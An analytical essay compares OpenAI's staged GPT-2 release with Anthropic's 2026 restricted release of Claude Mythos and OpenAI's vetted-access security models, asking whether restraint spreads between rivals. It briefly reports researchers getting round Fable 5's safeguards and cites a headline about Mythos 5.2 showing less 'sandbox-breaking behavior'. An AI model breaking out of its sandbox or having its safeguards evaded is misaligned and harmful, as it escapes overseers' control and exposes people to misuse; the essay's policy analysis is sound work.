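Developers arguably abandoned the caution of 2019. OpenAI published its reasons for each stage of GPT-2's release and invited outsiders to challenge them. With GPT-3, it delayed the paper without saying so and then sold access to the model. Other developers published comparable models in a single step, and Meta moved from vetting researchers to open release within a year. No developer in these cases released a smaller model, waited to see how people misused it, and then decided whether to release a larger one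 that was already finished.

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reaches the opposite conclusion. It agrees that staged release did not catch on, but argues that developers instead began securing models before releasing them. They hired people to attack their models, tested the models for dangerous abilities, published reports on the results and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Chip Huyen had predicted that GPT-2 would set a precedent, and The Decoder concludes that it did, though in a form nobody had expected.

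This describes hosted models well. Their developers test them more than OpenAI tested GPT-2 before announcing it, and can correct mistakes after launch. *Staged release* even suggests that a slow rollout would be unnecessary if a laboratory tested its models well and monitored their use. Its author thought that no laboratory yet did both well, and that gradual access would matter more once a small advance could enable a catastrophe. Most new models at the time were only slightly better than the last, so there was little to gain from releasing them gradually.

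The Decoder's explanation fits open weights less well, although it counts Meta's LLaMA models among its examples. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so tests have to establish whether it is safe before release. One commenter replying to *Staged release* therefore argued that open weights were the case in which developers still needed to release models in stages.

Testing also does not settle what a developer should do when a model fails. The developer can add safeguards and release the model anyway, restrict it to a few users, or withhold it. For most of the period after GPT-3, developers judged that safeguards were enough, so they did not have to choose between restricting a model and withholding it until the restricted releases of 2026.

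## Whether restraint spreads to rivals: GPT-2 compared with Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. A week later OpenAI released a security model only to customers it had vetted. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it had hoped other developers would show similar restraint, but only a university team, a start-up and a student did. OpenAI may have had other reasons for restricting its security model, but if Anthropic's decision was the cause, restraint can also spread between two of the largest competitors in AI.

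### What would count as imitation

A rival imitates a developer's restraint if that restraint leads it to release a model less widely than it otherwise would have. The developer's decision might convince the rival that the danger is real. It might also mean that the rival loses fewer customers by waiting, because a competitor that is holding back is not taking them. In the inequality that Askell and Brundage used, public restraint raises p, a company's estimate of the chance that its rival will behave responsibly.

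The main alternative is that both companies built similar models at about the same time. They would then face the same danger, the same worried customers and the same officials, and could arrive at similar policies separately. Write I for imitation, S for similar capability and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(I | E) / P(S | E) = [P(I) / P(S)] × [P(E | I) / P(E | S)]

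A rival might restrict a powerful model soon after Anthropic did whether or not it was imitating Anthropic, so the timing is only weak evidence of imitation. A change of plan is much stronger evidence. Connor Leahy changed his plans when he cancelled the release of his GPT-2 copy.

The equivalent for a company would be changing its release plan after its rival's announcement, or restricting a model more tightly than it thought the risk required.

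### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic set out its reasons in *Project Glasswing* (2026). In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders could use the model to find and fix such flaws, but attackers could use it to break in. Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, and expected other developers' models to gain it soon.

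Anthropic gave eleven launch partners access to the model. Three were large cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four made hardware (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), and two sold security products (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others were the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them used the model as a hosted service, so none needed the weights. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

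The comparison with responsible disclosure fits Claude Mythos better than it fitted GPT-2, because a delay gives software makers time to repair flaws in their programs. Anthropic reported flaws to the software's maintainers. For many that were still unfixed, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, as the Partnership on AI had suggested researchers do when they delay a paper.

Anthropic invited other AI companies to help set standards for the industry and suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like this one. Google, one of its launch partners, was a competing developer of language models.

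On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The new group included more organisations from power, water and healthcare, which the first group had largely left out.

### OpenAI's security models

OpenAI had begun restricting access two months before Anthropic's announcement. On 5 February 2026, it described a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, which accompanied its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The public version of that model refused clearly malicious requests, and automatic filters checked for suspicious activity. These measures could also hinder legitimate security work, so OpenAI eased them for users who could verify their identity. Security teams that needed a more capable or more permissive model could apply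 to an invitation-only programme.

On 14 April OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a copy of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests and help with more specialised defensive work. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company started with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers because the model is more permissive. The post does not mention Anthropic or Mythos.

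OpenAI, however, disagreed about who should have access. It wrote that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quoted Fouad Matin, an OpenAI security researcher, as telling reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers". The article contrasted OpenAI's thousands of users with the roughly 40 organisations it counted as having Mythos Preview.

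Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI listed its first participants. Five of the 17 were also launch partners of Project Glasswing: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testing bodies in the United States and Britain.

OpenAI released its next general model, GPT-5.5, to the public in late April. On 30 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber would go first to "critical cyber defenders", in a post that Neowin reproduced. The limited preview began on 7 May. OpenAI explained the three levels of access in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026):

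- Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software.
- A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised tests of an organisation's defences, under closer checks on their accounts.

OpenAI had trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The public therefore had most of its ability through GPT-5.5, with filters, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview altogether.

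### Fable 5 and the export controls

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It gave Mythos 5 to the vetted partners. When filters flagged a Fable user's request as dangerous, usually because it concerned security or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that this did not happen in at least 95% of sessions. Dianne Na Penn, who managed Anthropic's research products, told her the company was releasing the model because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

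This confidence came a week after Anthropic had written that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. The two statements do not quite contradict each other. Anthropic had said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Penn admitted that Fable's would block some harmless requests, so Anthropic may have settled for strong filters without waiting for precise ones. But it also had a commercial reason to hurry, since it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release.

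Soon after the launch, researchers found a way around the safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls on both models, according to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a commentary from deeplearning.ai, reports that every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, needed a licence to use the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models worldwide, iTnews reported in *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. The government lifted the controls at the end of June.

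OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber while the controls were in force and met no such obstacle. The new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, so the government evidently was not applying a simple limit on capability. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* could not establish why the government treated the companies differently, but mentioned reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed.

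Officials also had less access to some later models. In September Kelly reported that Anthropic had for the first time left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its tests before a release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). The institute did test the next model, which Anthropic released in November in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5.2, while organisations had to apply for Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Business customers outside the vetting programme could use Mythos 5.2 indirectly, through a product that scans their code. On 30 November Anthropic announced that vetted American public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*,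 2026). By then Anthropic had restricted the least filtered version for almost eight months.

### Whether OpenAI imitated Anthropic

The February programme is the best evidence that OpenAI was not imitating Anthropic. OpenAI had already decided to check identities, give trusted users fewer refusals and keep its most permissive tools for invited teams. The April release added a new model to this system. Three days after the Mythos announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was not the only laboratory building such models or considering a release to defenders first.

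OpenAI may still have made its announcement earlier or larger because of Mythos. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* suggests this with the phrase "Not to be outdone", and adds that OpenAI had called GPT-5.4-Cyber too dangerous for general release. OpenAI's post is more restrained, describing a permissive version of a public model and plans to give more people access over time. A company that wanted to match its rival's publicity could have written such a post without holding back anything it had meant to release.

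The Decoder noted in April that OpenAI was about to finish a model code-named Spud. It suggested that if Spud turned out to have abilities like those of Mythos Preview, how OpenAI released it would show whether Anthropic had set a norm or remained an exception.

Spud became GPT-5.5, which Britain's AI Security Institute ran ten times on a simulated attack on a company's network. It completed the attack twice. Mythos Preview had done so three times in ten, and no model before it had succeeded, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. Yet OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview unsuitable for general use. On 14 April, OpenAI had written that it expected safeguards like its current ones to be enough for its more powerful upcoming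 models.

OpenAI therefore did not copy the unusual part of Anthropic's decision, which was to keep the whole model from the public. It restricted the versions with fewer refusals, as it had planned in February. The models' similar capabilities explain this well, and imitation adds little to the explanation. OpenAI's internal release plans from before 7 April could overturn this judgement if they showed that it had meant to sell GPT-5.4-Cyber to anyone who wanted it.

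Anthropic may instead have moved towards OpenAI. By June it had a filtered model for the public, and in October it opened a verification programme with three levels of access to its less filtered models, much like the arrangement OpenAI had described in May. But Anthropic had already promised a verification programme on 7 April, along with new safeguards that would eventually allow a wider release. Both companies seem to have been working towards the same system, with OpenAI further along.

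The export controls make later events harder to interpret. A laboratory that restricted a model after June might have been following Anthropic's example, or trying to avoid similar treatment by the government. OpenAI did keep a separate security model in its range. A comparison of test scores published with Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists both GPT-6 Cyber and OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began offering a separate security model before Mythos, so this is not new evidence of imitation.

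### The two cases compared

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Convincing samples; no measured harm at the announcement | Thousands of serious software flaws, some of which their makers had confirmed and fixed |
| What the developer withheld | Weights of the largest model, at first with no outside access | All public use; about 50 organisations had hosted access |
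| Length of delay | About nine months, until anyone could download the weights | About nine weeks, until the public could use a filtered model of the same class |
| Ease of replication | Two students published a full-size copy within about six months | A rival had a nearly equal model within weeks, but kept the weights |
| Commercial interest | Little; OpenAI was not selling the model | High; Anthropic charged for use and was preparing a stock market listing |
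| Government involvement | Little; Jack Clark described the release to Congress | Talks before the announcement, then export controls on the next models |
| Response of rivals | A few small developers held models back, at least one of them directly because of OpenAI | OpenAI restricted its permissive versions but released its general model |

The two delays are not equivalent, because OpenAI gave up control of GPT-2 after nine months, whereas Anthropic kept the weights of its models and could withdraw them, as it did in June. Anthropic looks quicker to relax if the delay is counted only until the public could use something similar, but it is much more cautious than OpenAI if the delay is counted until anyone could use the model without filters. Anthropic had still not allowed that by the end of November.

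Anthropic also had far better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, and it had a commercial rival with a similar model. If such evidence were enough to make restraint spread, restraint should have spread more easily in 2026. OpenAI took the danger seriously but concluded that filters and identity checks could deal with it, so the two companies disagreed about whether to withhold such a model even though both considered it dangerous.

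The GPT-2 release may have influenced Anthropic more through people who moved there from OpenAI than by example. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, including Clark, who had handled the public side of the release. He became Anthropic's head of public benefit in March 2026. Employees can carry a practice to a new company even if no competitor copies it.

### The charge of publicity

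Critics had called OpenAI's GPT-2 decision a publicity stunt. Altman, who now ran OpenAI, made a similar charge against Anthropic. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes him calling it "clearly incredible marketing" to tell people you have built a bomb and then add, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." The commentary warns that such marketing makes government intervention more likely.

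Altman ran a competing company that was also giving security tools to selected defenders first. His figure matches the value of the free usage credits Anthropic had promised its partners. But the partners would have to pay once the credits ran out, and a company can benefit from a reputation for building the most powerful model even while it limits sales.

Simon Willison, who has also written about GPT-2, accepted that calling a model too dangerous to release attracts attention. But he wrote on his blog that he expected Anthropic's caution to be justified, The Decoder reported. He wanted OpenAI to take part too, because its existing model had a good reputation for finding flaws.

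Schneier on Security called the decision to withhold the model "evidence of seriousness" but complained that outsiders had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic reported that security contractors had agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but it did not report how often the model raised false alarms. Even a model that finds every real flaw is much less useful to attackers and defenders if they must sort through thousands of false alarms. Hugh Zhang had similar difficulty judging GPT-2 in 2019 from samples that OpenAI had picked.

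The security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public, which suggests that Mythos Preview was less of an advance than it seemed. But the result is stronger evidence that smaller models can recognise such flaws than that they would have found them unaided, because checking code already known to contain a flaw can be much easier than searching an entire program.

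Later evidence supports Anthropic on the danger, though not on every claim about its model. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. That count includes flaws from every source, and it measures discoveries, not attacks. Bank of America also brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos had found, and it probably wouldn't have spent that much if Anthropic's warnings were only advertising.

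Reports of damage should be read with the same care. Several large American organisations suffered computer failures in November, and many people suspected that the rush to install fixes had caused them all. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found only one case, at the National Security Agency, that officials had publicly connected to AI. The agency was repairing a flaw that somebody had found with a great deal of help from AI.

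### How long a head start lasts

A restriction gives defenders a head start until attackers can use an equally capable model. How long that takes depends partly on whether the model has safeguards and how well they work. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were both public within nine weeks, but an attacker would first have had to get past their safeguards. Researchers got past Fable 5's in June, so the release dates are still relevant to estimating the head start.

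An open-weight model of similar ability would matter more, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. In February OpenAI expected many models with strong security skills, including open-weight ones, to become widely available "soon". On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. That would be between December 2026 and June 2027, about 8 to 14 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Neither company supported its forecast with a measurement of how far open-weight models trailed.

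Whether such a head start is long enough depends on how quickly people repair their software. Suppose defenders know about a set of flaws and fix half of those remaining every h months. After L months, the share still open is

2^(−L/h)

The table applies this to the dates above, with two invented repair speeds.

| End of the head start | Length | Still open if defenders fix half every 2 months | Still open if they fix half every 6 months |
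|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, if attackers evade its filters | About 2 weeks | 85% | 95% |
| Fable 5, if attackers evade its filters | 9 weeks | 49% | 79% |
| Early end of Anthropic's forecast | 8 months | 6% | 40% |
| Late end of Anthropic's forecast | 14 months | Under 1% | 20% |

If fixes are slow, a fifth of the flaws remain open after even the longest of these delays. Anthropic wrote in June that defenders were now held back mostly by the time it took to check flaws, report them and install fixes, rather than by finding them. Giving the model to more organisations does little to speed up that work if they are already struggling with the flaws it has found, although many of Anthropic's partners were also using it to write fixes.

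The choice of partners affects the result too. Schneier on Security argued that large software companies were a sensible first group, but about 50 of them could not replace specialists' knowledge of fields such as medical devices and industrial machinery. An attacker with that knowledge might find flaws in products that none of the partners had examined. Anthropic's expansion in June, two months into the head start, reached some of these industries.

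Defenders also have to search for flaws again when a better model appears. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with successive versions of Claude throughout 2026. One of its engineers, Brian Grinstead, said each round had left fewer and subtler flaws to find, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 known flaws in Anthropic's own test. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had found 78.3%. A rival that matches last spring's model therefore mainly threatens software whose owners haven't yet fixed the flaws that model could find.
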